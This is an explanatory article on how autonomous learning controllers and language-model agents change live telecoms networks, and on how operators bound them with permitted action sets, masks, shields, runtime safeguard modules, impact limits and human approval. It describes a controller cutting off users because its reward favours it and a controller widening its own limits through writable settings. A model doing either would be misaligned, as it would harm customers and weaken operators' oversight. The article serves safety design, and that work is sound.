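# Who approves what autonomous controllers may do in telecoms networks and other critical infrastructure

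## How a learning controller changes a live network

A learning controller is software that chooses network settings using a policy learned from data or from trial and reward. In a mobile network, it can switch radio cells off at night to save electricity, move phones from a crowded cell to a quiet one, or change how much capacity a business customer's traffic receives. Engineers have long made these changes by hand or written fixed rules for them. Telecoms operators, the companies that run the networks, are beginning to let learning controllers make some of these changes on live networks without a person approving each one.

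Governments count communications as critical infrastructure because so many other services fail when the network fails. Someone calling an ambulance, for example, needs a radio cell within reach, free capacity on that cell and a working link from it to the rest of the network. In many countries, a phone with no signal from its own operator can place an emergency call over a rival's network, but only where a rival has coverage. Card payments, hospital communications and the remote control of electricity substations also depend on telecoms networks, some of them on the same cells.

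### The network and its settings

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that phones connect to by radio. It consists of base stations, each of which provides one or more cells. A cell is the area that one radio carrier serves from one site. The transport network, made up of fibre and microwave links, connects the base stations to the core network. The core network checks subscribers' identities, sets up calls and data sessions, and passes traffic to the internet and other operators. A management system collects measurements and alarms from all three parts and sends back configuration changes.

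Radio settings often trade one user's service against another's. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) gives several examples. Raising transmit power helps phones at the edge of a cell but increases interference with neighbouring cells. A controller can tilt an antenna up to extend coverage or down to confine the signal. A handover threshold sets when a phone moves from one cell to the next, so a small offset to it can shift load between them. A controller can also turn radio units off, or change the resources of a slice, which is a share of the network set aside for one service or group of customers.

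The core network can also use learning controllers. In Release 19, 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, added a function that predicts the quality users will experience under different settings. The core's policy function can then use those predictions to choose the settings for a data session, as *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) explains. In earlier releases, the core found suitable values by applying a setting, checking the result and trying again.

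### Reinforcement learning and the sleeping cell

Base stations account for 73 to 77 per cent of a mobile network's energy use, according to recent figures cited in *Scalable machine learning-based approaches for energy saving in densely deployed Open RAN* (Liang, Al-Tahmeesschi and colleagues, 2026). Operators size them for the busiest hours, so much of the equipment serves almost nobody at four in the morning. Many sites have a coverage cell, which reaches the whole area, and a capacity cell, which adds speed. The standard remedy is to switch off the capacity cell when demand is low and reactivate it when needed, according to the 3GPP text reproduced in itecspec's *Specification level requirements*. The text also covers capacity cells that other cells only partly overlap. Switching off one of these can leave a gap in coverage unless a neighbouring cell extends its reach.

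Deciding when to switch off a cell to save energy is difficult because traffic keeps changing and other cells have to carry the displaced traffic. Even though the sleeping cell saves energy, the whole network can end up using more, according to *Non-RT RIC & A1/R1 interface* (2025). The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for radio networks built from several suppliers' parts, wrote the document, and the European standards institute ETSI reissued it.

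Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to learn such decisions. A controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns to choose actions that raise it. Liang and colleagues trained RL controllers for simulated networks of 6 to 24 radio units, the radio unit being the part of a base station that transmits. At each time step the controller receives a description of the network, its state: the data rate of every user, the position of every user, the load on every radio unit, and which units were on a moment before. Its action is a row of ones and zeros, one digit per unit, where 1 means on and 0 means asleep. The reward for the step is

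r = −w₁ × (P / P_max) − w₂ × (K_unsat / K)

where P is the power the network draws, P_max the power it would draw with every unit on, K_unsat the number of users below their required data rate, and K the number of users in all. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the price of energy against the price of a dissatisfied user. The researchers tried 1 and 1, 1 and 3, and 1 and 10, and settled on 1 and 5.

With those weights, putting enough units to sleep to cut power by 40 per cent of P_max raises the reward by 0.4. If the same action leaves 8 per cent of users below their required rate, the reward falls by 5 × 0.08, which is also 0.4. If fewer than 8 per cent fall short, the controller scores higher on that step by saving energy than by serving everybody. Liang and colleagues first wrote the problem as minimising energy subject to a minimum rate for every user, then turned the minimum into a penalty so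 that RL could handle it. They argue that a large enough w₂ discourages persistent violations and comes close to the original problem in practice, but this is based on simulations and does not guarantee every user the minimum rate.

The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that maps each state to an action. Training adjusts it to increase the total reward over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Later rewards matter here because waking a unit uses extra energy and because users move, so a controller that considered only the current step would switch units on and off too often. In deep Q-learning, one of the training methods in the study, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After each step, the method compares this estimate with r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), the reward just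 received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference.

How designers define a controller's actions affects what it can do to the network. If one action sets every unit on or off at once, six units give 2⁶, or 64, possible actions, and 24 units give nearly 17 million. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that switches a single unit per step, which leaves 12 actions for six units and 48 for 24. This version learns faster. Because it switches only one unit at a time, it can't turn off a whole district in one step, but it also reacts slowly when traffic changes across the area.

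To learn, a controller has to explore, which means trying actions that it does not yet rate as best. In one of the designs, the neural network gives each unit a number between 0 and 1, and a unit stays on if its number exceeds 0.5. During training, the software first adds random noise to the numbers, so a unit at 0.55 sometimes goes to sleep. On a live network, that would mean experimenting on customers. Cinemre and colleagues report that O-RAN specifications bar untrained models and require offline training and validation before release. A controller with a finished policy then only computes an action from each new state, though some states on the live network may be unlike any in its training.

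In simulation, the version that pools training across several regions saved more than half of the network's energy while maintaining service quality. There is less evidence from physical equipment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, describes EExAPP, a reinforcement-learning sleep controller that Lu and colleagues tried on a testbed with commercial radio units and smartphones. Deployments on live networks raise the separate question of how suppliers and operators approve them.

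A language-model agent, which is a system built on a large language model, does similar work by planning network changes and carrying them out through software tools. An engineer might ask it, in ordinary words, to cut energy use in the northern suburbs tonight without hurting service. The agent could then query the load on each cell, list candidate cells and submit a configuration change. Unlike the sleep controller above, which can only output a row of ones and zeros, an agent outputs text, including commands. What it can change depends on the tools and access rights that the operator gives it. With wide enough rights, it could retune antennas or rewrite the thresholds under which an RL controller works. It can start without a reward signal from this particular network because it works from general training and written instructions. It usually takes seconds or longer to compose a plan,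 so it is better suited to the slower kinds of control.

### Two controllers at two speeds

Any of these systems runs inside a control loop, which 3GPP divides into four steps: monitor, analyse, decide and execute. In an open loop a person intervenes in at least one step, typically by choosing the action. A closed control loop runs through all four without anybody. People still act from outside it, as ETSI's *Management and orchestration; Management services for communication service assurance; Requirements* (2023) makes plain: they set the goals and the boundaries within which the loop may adjust things. When the loop can no longer meet its goal within those boundaries, it has to notify a person or another management system, and either can take over the decisions and so open the loop again. (Operators also grade how much of a task runs without people, on scales of autonomy level.)

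The O-RAN Alliance's architecture has two platforms for applications that run closed loops in the radio network. Each is called a RAN intelligent controller, or RIC, and need not contain any learning itself. The slower, "non-real-time" RIC is part of the management system and hosts applications called rApps. The faster, "near-real-time" RIC is closer to the base stations and hosts xApps. Base stations also run very fast loops of their own, such as the scheduling that divides radio capacity among phones. The table gives the time scales from ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026).

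| Where the loop runs | Typical cycle | Applications | Route to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower RIC | 1 second or more | rApps | A1 policies to the faster RIC; O1 configuration through the management system |
| Faster RIC | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApps | E2 messages to base stations |
| Base station | Can be under 10 milliseconds | Built-in functions such as scheduling | Internal |

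E2, O1 and A1 are interfaces. E2 carries measurements from base stations to the faster RAN intelligent controller (RIC) and control messages back. The management system uses O1 for configuration, faults and performance data. The slower RIC uses A1 to send policies, which are structured instructions that guide or constrain applications on the faster RIC. The reference software built by the O-RAN SC community creates A1 policies from a machine-readable template for each policy type. A policy can cover a single phone or a group of them.

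When control loops at different speeds serve the same purpose, ETSI makes it a condition of stability that the slower loop be much slower than the faster one. Otherwise, the slower loop would correct the network before the faster one had finished responding to the slower loop's last instruction.

### One decision, from measurement to changed cell

Catalan-Cid, Aleixendri and colleagues (2026), in *ONDT*, ran the whole chain for cell sleep on commercial RIC software connected to an emulated radio network. They modelled a busy, a moderate and a quiet site on an operator's traffic data, and ran 72 hours of traffic with up to 1,000 active users. The service target was 5 megabits per second per user, with a tolerance of 15 per cent for falling short. A machine-learning model used recent load to choose when to switch cells off, and an RL policy could replace it without changing the other steps.

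1. The emulated base stations send regular reports over E2, with the load on each cell and the data rates of its users. An xApp on the faster RIC receives them and publishes them in a shared database.
2. An rApp on the slower RIC reads the recent load figures. Its model estimates whether a capacity cell can stay off for the next control period without harming service. The readings have to hold steady for a set time before the rApp acts, so that cells do not flip on and off.
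3. The rApp writes the result into an A1 policy of the energy-saving type, which has one field for the objective and another for a percentage.
4. The xApp receives the policy and translates it into an E2 message that changes the cell's configuration.
5. The base station applies the change. In the O-RAN Alliance's account of the procedure, it first moves the cell's phones to another carrier or cell.
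6. New measurements arrive. If users' data rates fall short more often than the tolerance allows, the rApp orders the cell back on, this time by a plain rule with no model involved.

The loop cut energy use by about 35 per cent on average and raised the share of shortfalls in data rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Catalan-Cid and colleagues set out to test their platform rather than the algorithm, so the figures illustrate the trade-off more than they measure what an operator would gain.

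The same cell can be put to sleep in other ways, with a different component making the decision. An rApp can skip the xApp and have the management system write the new configuration straight to the base station over O1. Alternatively, the xApp can choose which cells to switch, as in a pair of applications built by Rimedo Labs, a software supplier. Its rApp sends only thresholds over A1, and its xApp switches individual cells within them. *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) tested the pair and found essentially no effect on users' data rates at low load. Elsewhere in the test, it recorded a drop in service that the researchers thought large enough for an operator to want gentler settings. Under 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, an operator can also configure a base station to switch cells off by itself, without a RIC, under policies the operator can supply.

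### Which actions, how much effect, on whose authority

Whichever route the message takes, an operator must decide which actions the controller may take. For cell sleep, this means listing the cells it may switch on or off and the conditions for each. The list could include a capacity cell that sits wholly inside a coverage cell but leave out the only cell on a mountain road. A controller's permitted action set is the set of actions it may take in a given state of the network.

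A list of permitted actions does not limit how much each action affects service, because the same action can have very different effects at different times. Switching off a particular cell might move three phones to other cells at four in the morning and several thousand on the evening of a football match. An impact limit caps the effect on service, such as the number of users affected or calls lost, rather than restricting the setting that changes.

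The researchers chose the 15 per cent tolerance and the weight of 5 in the two energy studies, and no customer's service depended on them. On a live network, the same numbers would help determine how many customers get less service than they need, and perhaps whether an emergency call gets through on the first attempt. Approval is the decision, by someone with authority, to allow an action, a class of actions, a model or a limit onto that network. The person who gives it may work for the operator or for the supplier that trained the model, and may never see the individual switch-offs that follow.

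## Permitted actions and how they are defined

The sleep controller that Liang and colleagues trained for six radio units can output any of 64 combinations of on and off. An operator might allow only some of them, and fewer at six in the evening than at four in the morning. Let A be all the actions the controller can output and s the state of the network. The permitted action set A(s) is a subset of A that changes with s. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, express the same idea as a mask, a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is permitted in state s and 0 if not:

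A(s) = { a in A : m(s, a) = 1 }

The permitted set is separate from the reward. Suppose 24 equal radio units serve 400 users, and one unit, the only cell on a mountain road, serves two of them. Under the weights that Liang and colleagues chose, putting that unit to sleep adds 0.04 to the reward because it saves about 4 per cent of full power, and subtracts 5 × 2/400, or 0.025, because two users lose service. The controller therefore scores higher by cutting them off. If the permitted set leaves that unit out, the controller cannot put it to sleep, whatever the reward.

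Designers who can't work out the mask in advance usually add a penalty for forbidden actions to the reward. Reboul and colleagues call this a fundamentally flawed way to learn. Whether an action is allowed is fixed, while rewards vary from one attempt to the next. A controller that receives both as one number has to average over repeated attempts, even though repeating a known violation provides no new information.

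Access rights determine which interfaces a controller can reach and which settings it can change. An rApp with write access to a cell's configuration can typically set any valid value at any hour, so it can do much more than the operator wants it to. The gap can be even wider for a language-model agent with a general configuration tool. Such an agent's action is a tool call with its arguments, and separate software has to check those arguments because the agent can write any text into them.

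### Ways to write the set

The table shows six ways to write a permitted set, with invented examples. In it, x is the current value of a setting, x′ the proposed value and x₀ the default.

| Form | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The action is on the list | Sleep or wake cells 12, 15 and 31 only |
| Range | x′ lies between x₀ − D and x₀ + D | Handover threshold within 3 dB of its default |
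| Maximum step | x′ lies between x − d and x + d | No more than 1 dB per change |
| Rate limit | At least T has passed since the last change | One change every 15 minutes |
| Scope | The cell, area and hour are all in the approved sets | Northern suburbs, 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. |
| State rule | A test on s and a comes out true | Sleep only while the coverage cell is on and under 40 per cent load |

A decibel (dB) is a logarithmic unit for signal strength. Operators can combine these forms, and the standards define attributes, including scope, for some of them.

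*PandORA*, an earlier study of RL controllers by Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues, used a fixed list of permitted actions. Its controllers divide 50 blocks of radio capacity among three slices: one for mobile broadband, one for machine-type devices such as sensors, and one for traffic that needs very short delays. The list contains 16 of the 1,326 possible divisions. All 16 give broadband at least 6 blocks, machine-type devices at least 3 and the low-delay slice at least 5, so every slice gets some capacity whatever the neural network outputs.

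When base stations automatically tune their handover thresholds to avoid failed handovers, 3GPP requires the management system to set a maximum deviation from the default and a minimum time between changes. iTecSpec's *Management services for SON*, a copy of the related 3GPP management text, gives the values an operator can choose. The deviation can be up to 10 dB on either side of the default, with separate upper and lower bounds. The minimum time can be anything from zero, which removes this limit, to 604,800 seconds (one week).

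3GPP's *Rel-17 Draft CR 28.541 Correct maximumDeviationHoTrigger for D-LBO*, a draft amendment, lists the same limits for the function that balances load between cells and marks them as writable. A controller with write access to them could widen its own range, so an operator who wants the limits to hold has to deny it that access.

A state rule can leave the controller with no permitted action. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a self-driving system that removes unsafe lane changes and falls back on adaptive cruise control if no lane change remains. A sleep controller also needs a fallback. Waking every cell is a more natural default than doing nothing, which is a poor choice if traffic is rising and half the cells are asleep.

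### What a larger action set did in PandORA

Tsampazi and colleagues also compared action sets. Some controllers could only change how the slices divided the capacity. Others could only choose one of three scheduling rules for each of the three slices, which gives 27 combinations. A scheduling rule determines the order in which phones receive capacity. A third group could do both, and the researchers count 43 actions for it, the sum of 16 capacity divisions and 27 scheduling combinations. They trained the controllers offline and ran them in Colosseum, a radio network emulator, with one base station and six phones.

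Two controllers had the same reward and the same discount on later rewards. The one that could only divide capacity gave a median broadband rate of 4.11 megabits per second and sent 26 machine-type packets. The one that could also choose scheduling rules gave 4.17 megabits per second, about 1 per cent more, but sent only 16 packets, a drop of more than a third. The median queue length for low-delay traffic was zero in both cases.

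The researchers recovered part of the loss without changing the action set. Raising the reward weight on machine-type packets more than sixfold brought the count back to 21. With the original weights, sending measurements to the controller every 250 milliseconds instead of every second brought it to 25. The controller with both kinds of action and the new weights had the best broadband rate in the first layout. In a second layout, with moving phones and heavier traffic, a pair of controllers, each with one kind of action, beat it by about 16 per cent. A ranking of action sets from one small network may therefore not hold on another.

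### What a schema can reject

In the O-RAN SC software, each type of A1 policy has a schema, a template that sets out the fields a policy must contain and the values each field may take. When a request for a new policy reaches the faster RIC, a component called the A1 Mediator checks it against the schema for its type. If the request fits, the mediator sends the policy to every xApp registered for that type.

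For example, the schema for an energy-saving policy might require an objective from a short list and a whole number from 0 to 100. A request that omits the number, writes it as "forty" or sets it to 140 does not match the schema, so no xApp receives it. Checking requests against the schema is a useful first filter for a language-model agent, which can invent fields.

The mediator checks a request against the schema but not against the load on the cells, so it can enforce a list or a range but not a rule that depends on the network's state. For example, it accepts a request for 100 per cent regardless of the effect on the network at the time. It also checks each policy separately, although O-RAN SC expects xApps to handle several policies of one type at the same time, and two valid policies can conflict.

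### Masking and shielding

Action masking enforces the permitted set inside the controller. As *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) explains, the software removes actions that are invalid in the current state before the algorithm picks one. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask removes the first, the software sets that probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. In deep Q-learning, the controller takes the permitted action with the highest Q(s, a). The training update needs the same restriction, or it will value states based on actions the controller can never take there.

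Engineers can write a mask by hand from what they know about the network, or train a model to produce it. A trained mask can be wrong, so it needs its own checks.

Shielding usually acts later. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) describes a shield as software that monitors a controller's actions and corrects them only when they break a specification. In its stricter form, a shield uses a formal model of the system to block any action that could lead to a forbidden state, even several steps later. The calculation works backwards:

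1. Start with every state that is not forbidden.
2. Remove each state in which every action could lead, in some case the model allows, to a forbidden or removed state.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.
4. Permit an action only if every state it could lead to is among those that remain.

Looking ahead matters because cells take time to wake. Suppose the load on a coverage cell must never exceed 90 per cent, a sleeping capacity cell needs five minutes to wake, and load rises by at most 4 percentage points a minute. A mask that checks only the next moment would let the capacity cell sleep with the coverage cell at 85 per cent. Two minutes later the load could be 93 per cent, and the capacity cell would need at least three more minutes to wake. A shield allows for the 20 points that load could rise during a full wake-up. It stops the controller from putting the capacity cell to sleep if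 that would leave the coverage cell above 70 per cent, and requires the controller to start waking the capacity cell once the load reaches that level.

The guarantee holds only if the measurements are current and the model is right about which cells cover which ground, how long a cell takes to wake and how fast traffic can rise. If demand rises by 10 percentage points a minute at the end of a football match, instead of the 4 the model assumes, it goes from 70 to 120 per cent of the coverage cell's capacity before a sleeping cell can wake. The calculation also grows quickly as cells are added, because it has to cover every combination of sleeping cells at every level of load.

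Some designers define permitted actions using forecasts instead of the worst case. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* mentions a system that masks actions based on predictions of where other vehicles will be, so the system's guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Finding the safe settings while the network runs

Sometimes nobody can write the mask in advance. Reboul and colleagues give an example from civil engineering, where checking whether a design change meets the constraints may take extensive simulation. They study a controller that learns the mask by trying actions. They assume that each attempt reveals an exact score for how far the action is from the boundary between valid and invalid actions. At any point, the controller can sort the actions in each state into those known to be valid, those known to be invalid and those not yet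 classified.

A controller that avoids actions it could know are invalid provably makes at most d mistakes, where d is the number of features used to describe a state and an action. Any method's worst-case losses also provably grow in proportion to d. A mistake in a design program wastes computing time, but on a live network it could cause dropped calls, and the measurements there are noisy.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, deal with noisy measurements. They start from a specification, such as a minimum data rate, and define the safe region as the settings u for which

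P(specification met | do(u)) ≥ δ

Here do(u) means that somebody deliberately sets u. The probability can differ from the one in past records, because engineers tend to choose particular settings at particular times, such as when traffic is heavy.

Hammar and colleagues consider existing methods unsuitable for complex radio networks. Traditional control theory needs equations for how the system changes over time, which are unrealistic to expect for a radio network. Most safe RL methods learn offline, which may produce a safe policy but does not keep the learning itself safe. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose experiments, but it treats the network as a black box. It therefore needs more data and is more likely to mistake a coincidence for a cause.

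Their method begins with a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which others. The test network's graph has 220 variables and 367 links. The software first observes the network and uses the graph to estimate, from records alone, what some changes would do. It then runs experiments, using a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict how likely each setting is to meet the specification and how uncertain that prediction is. A setting counts as safe only if the predicted probability minus a margin for uncertainty is at least δ. The software next tries the safe setting with the most uncertainty per unit of cost.

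The test bed ran four 5G base stations in software on two servers, with emulated radio links. After 168 hours of monitoring, Hammar and colleagues set two tasks. The first was to find how much processor capacity each part of the base-station software could have while data rates stayed above 5 megabits per second and power stayed below 95 watts. The second was to find how far the load on two neighbouring cells could differ before one handed a phone to the other, while jitter, the variation in packet delay, stayed below 3.75 milliseconds.

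On the handover task, the method needed about a tenth as many samples as a version without the causal estimates. On the processor task, the estimates made little difference, because the monitoring had covered only 0.6 to 1.0 processor cores out of a range of 0.3 to 3. The monitoring for the handover task had covered every threshold in the range, so some of the risk of trying bad thresholds came before the researchers began counting unsafe trials.

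In a small simulation of edge servers, the new method made about 6 unsafe trials before it settled, while two established safe RL methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, made more than 60,000 each. The comparison is somewhat uneven because those two are designed to find one good policy, not to map the whole safe region. Hammar and colleagues did not run them on the test bed, where 60,000 trials at 15 seconds each would take 250 hours.

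The safety levels in the test-bed experiment were modest. With δ at 0.8, a "safe" setting may break the specification one time in five. The confidence level of 0.7 leaves up to a 30 per cent chance that the estimated region contains settings worse than that. Raising the confidence level to 1 would stop the learning, because the margin for uncertainty in the researchers' formula grows without limit as the level approaches 1, and no setting with any uncertainty left would count as safe. The researchers write that a level of 1 would prevent unsafe trials but might slow learning. The proof assumes that the effects of the settings stay the same over time. Hammar and colleagues note that an operator can run the method on a test bed or digital twin first, then give the resulting region to an RL controller as its permitted set.

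### From safe actions to a safe controller

A controller can be unsafe even if every action it may take was judged safe, because each judgement may hold only for the state in which it was made. Suppose engineers test a 1 dB change to a handover threshold, see no harm and permit any step of up to 1 dB. Twenty 1 dB steps in the same direction would move the threshold by 20 dB, which nobody has tested. This could easily happen with automatic load balancing, because 3GPP has base stations express a proposed change as the difference between the current and new values.

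A rate limit only slows the drift. With 15 minutes between changes, the twenty steps take just under five hours. A range measured from the default stops the drift, because even the widest range 3GPP allows blocks the eleventh 1 dB step. But if someone resets the default to the threshold's drifted value, the range moves too.

Suppose two neighbouring cells can each provide coverage while the other sleeps. An engineer might put both on a fixed list of cells the controller may put to sleep. The controller could then put both to sleep, leaving a hole in coverage. A rule based on the network's current state can prevent this by forbidding the controller to put one cell to sleep while the other is off. The rule still fails if the controller can switch off both cells in one action and the software checks each cell separately, or if another controller switches off the neighbour in the same second.

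The argument does work with a stricter definition of "safe", under which an action is safe in a given state if every state it can lead to is outside the forbidden set and offers at least one safe action. If the network starts in a state with a safe action and the controller takes only safe actions, the network never reaches a forbidden state. A shield gives this guarantee if its model correctly represents everything else that changes the network, including other controllers and customers.

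Small risks also add up. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,000 actions in less than 17 hours. Some harm also occurs without the network entering a forbidden state, as when a phone call survives forty handovers but has a short gap at each. Catching this kind of harm requires limits on outcomes as well as on actions.

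### Ciena's separate safeguard

Ciena, a US maker of network equipment, holds a European patent on a safeguard that sits outside the learning controller. In it, Ong, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Systems and Methods for Safeguarding Artificial Intelligence-Based Network Control and Proactive Network*, consider three other approaches: designing the AI system and its reward to discourage harmful actions, having several AI systems check each other, and testing on a small network first. They raise five objections:

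- A reward prevents harmful actions only as well as it encourages or discourages choices on the basis of past outcomes.
- Copies of one trained model in different parts of a network can learn different behaviour, with chaotic results for the services that cross them.
- The reward can lose its influence as the system learns new actions and outcomes.
- Several AI systems can agree on a harmful action, or each learn bad behaviour separately.
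- A system that does well in a small trial may fail on a larger network, or change afterwards as it keeps learning.

The objections about diverging copies and fading rewards apply mainly to controllers that keep learning after deployment. They do not apply to a controller with a fixed policy unless someone retrains it.

Ciena's safeguard module is a runtime check between the AI system and the software that sends commands to the network. It can build its own view of the network from measurements and alarms, and it uses predetermined rules and thresholds to allow, block or modify each action. In an example in Ciena's patent, the AI system estimates a value of 12 dB, and a cruder rule-based method gives 15 dB, plus or minus 4. The module accepts the AI system's estimate because it lies between 11 and 19 dB, but would reject an estimate of 4 dB.

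Ong and colleagues want to keep the AI system's accuracy while limiting its rare large errors. They describe a neural network that estimated a property of optical fibre to within 0.2 dB in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. In the rest, its errors were seemingly unlimited. The module can also refer an action to a person for confirmation if it is ambiguous or affects critical services. It can return the telecoms network to an earlier state, or stop the AI system and let a rule-based algorithm take over.

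The module avoids the objections to reward design because it doesn't rely on a reward. It can apply the same bounds to every copy of a model, though the copies can still behave differently within them. It is also less likely than a second AI system to repeat the controller's mistake, especially if it collects its own data. But if engineers use the same wrong list of neighbouring cells for the controller's mask and the module's rules, neither will catch the error.

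The objection to small trials is harder to answer. The module needs no training on a small network, as Ong and colleagues point out, but people still have to choose thresholds that suit the full one. According to the patent, the network will avoid certain conditions that the operator considers catastrophic, but this can hold only for conditions that someone has written into the rules and that the measurements reveal in time. Within those limits, the module can catch drift that a step limit misses, because a threshold on the network's current load applies however many small steps led there.

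Ong and colleagues accept that the module may make the network less efficient and will sometimes block actions it should have allowed. The module also has a passthrough mode that disables its effect, so an operator, or anyone else with permission to switch that mode on, can remove all of its limits with one setting.

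## Limits on the effect of an action

Suppose a rule lets a controller lower any cell's transmit power by up to half (3 dB). A cut of that size takes about 18 per cent off a circular cell's radius and a third off its area, if the signal fades with distance at the rate that Hussain, Gurer and colleagues (2026) use for a simulated cell in *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN*. In a city centre, phones in the lost area move to neighbouring cells and their owners notice little, but in a valley with one cell and no rival network, people in the lost area can no longer call an ambulance.

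The rule permits both cuts because it limits only the setting. An impact limit could forbid any action that leaves a place without emergency coverage, which would allow the cut in the city and block it in the valley. Software can check a 3 dB limit by reading the request, but an impact limit is harder to enforce because the software has to predict the effect on service, or measure it afterwards and reverse the action if it breaks the limit.

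### What to measure

The size of an effect is how much worse service gets for each user, from a small effect such as a slower download to a large one such as a failed call. Duration is the time from the first loss of service until service returns, which can be long after someone restores the old setting.

The number of users exposed is the number who would lose service if the action went wrong. An operator can estimate it beforehand by counting the phones connected to the cells involved. Reversibility describes whether the network can return to its earlier state and how fast, though even a quick reversal can come too late for someone making an emergency call.

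The user-hour, which multiplies the number of users affected by the hours they lose service, is a convenient single measure, but it doesn't distinguish a short outage for many people from a long one for a few. Cutting off 5,000 people for an hour comes to 5,000 user-hours, and so does cutting off five people for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A limit in user-hours therefore needs a separate cap on how long anyone can be without service.

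Averages across users can also hide poor service to some of them. In Hussain and colleagues' simulation, the target was for at most 5 per cent of urgent data packets to miss their deadlines. A fixed scheduler met the target overall, at 3.73 per cent, but the rate for the worst-served user was 7.57 per cent.

### Averages, single steps and worst cases

The standard way to give a learning controller an impact limit is a constrained decision problem, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and training looks for the policy that will

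maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here E means the expected value, t counts the steps, γ is the discount on later steps and d is the limit. If the cost is measured in user-hours, d is too, so an approver can understand what the limit means. The weight of 5 on dissatisfied users in Liang and colleagues' sleep controller has no such direct meaning.

A common training method, the Lagrangian method, still subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, but it adjusts the weight λ as it goes:

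λ ← max(0, λ + η × (estimated cost − d))

The weight λ rises while the policy's cost is above d and falls while it is below d. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

The discount can make d misleading. With γ at 0.95 and a decision every 100 milliseconds, an outage nine seconds from now counts 1 per cent as much as one now. Designers can avoid this by capping the undiscounted average cost per step, another form of constraint that *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists.

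A limit on expected cost also guarantees little during training. Constrained methods typically meet their limits on average and most reliably near the end of training, according to research cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*. In an experiment in *OnSlicing* (2021), a controller with a fixed penalty for breaking service agreements broke them more than 30 per cent of the time while learning online, whereas the rule-based policy it was meant to improve on never broke them.

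Designers can limit measures other than the average. In the table, Z is the total cost over a chosen period, such as a night or a month.

| Limit on | Condition |
|---|---|
| The average | E[Z] ≤ d |
| Every step | cₜ ≤ w for every t |
| The probability of a breach | P(Z > h) ≤ ε |
| The worst cases | CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d |

A cap that applies at every step stops a controller from offsetting one very bad minute with many good ones. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) count such caps among the constraints that are most common in practice and hardest to satisfy. Shielding is one way to enforce them.

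CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose a controller causes no loss on 95 nights out of 100, and losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400 user-hours on the other five. The average loss is 5 user-hours a night, but CVaR for the worst 5 per cent is 100. If the largest loss were 40,000 user-hours instead of 400, CVaR would rise to 8,020, but a cap on the probability of losing more than 50 user-hours would be no harder to meet, because such a loss would still occur on one night in 100.

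*Risk-Aware Optimization of Age of Information in the Internet of Things* (2020) explains that CVaR is the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches zero. An operator can choose how cautious to be by setting α. *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (2023) describes a controller with an adjustable level of risk and its trial on a physical mobile-network testbed.

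### Which limit to sign

An action might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting off 5,000 users for an hour and no other harmful effect. Its expected loss of service would be 5,000 / 10,000, or 0.5 user-hours, which is within an average limit of 1 user-hour per action. But a controller that takes 10,000 such actions a month would cause one outage a month on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one outage in any month is about 63 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent.

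The table applies five possible limits to this action.

| Limit | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 1 user-hour per action | 0.5 | Yes |
| No possible loss above 1,000 user-hours from one action | 5,000 | No |
| At most a 1 in 1,000 chance per action of losing over 1,000 user-hours | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| At most a 1 per cent chance per month of losing over 1,000 user-hours | About 63 per cent | No |
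| CVaR of at most 10 user-hours for the worst 1 per cent of actions | 50 | No |

The CVaR is only 50 because outages make up a hundredth of the worst 1 per cent of actions, and the rest do no harm. If the operator used the worst 10 per cent instead, the CVaR would fall to 5 and the action would pass.

Approving only a per-action limit leaves the total harm unlimited, because the controller can act any number of times. A better choice is to limit the expected harm from all its actions in a month. With a limit of 500 user-hours a month, for example, the controller could take an action with an expected harm of 0.5 user-hours up to 1,000 times.

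The monthly limit still depends on the estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is no higher, an operator would need about 30,000 independent trials without an outage, which would take three months at 10,000 actions a month.

For this reason, the approver should also cap the number of users that the controller can put at risk at once. With a cap of 500, an hour-long outage causes at most 500 user-hours of lost service, even if the estimate of its probability was badly wrong. The cap has to apply to the total across all changes in progress. Otherwise, twenty actions that each put 500 different users at risk could cut off 10,000 people if they shared a fault.

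Such a cap will block some useful changes, including almost any change to a link that serves a whole city. An operator can send those changes to a person for approval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design for O-RAN controllers that includes human approval for high-impact changes to slices or routing.

### Predicting the effect before acting

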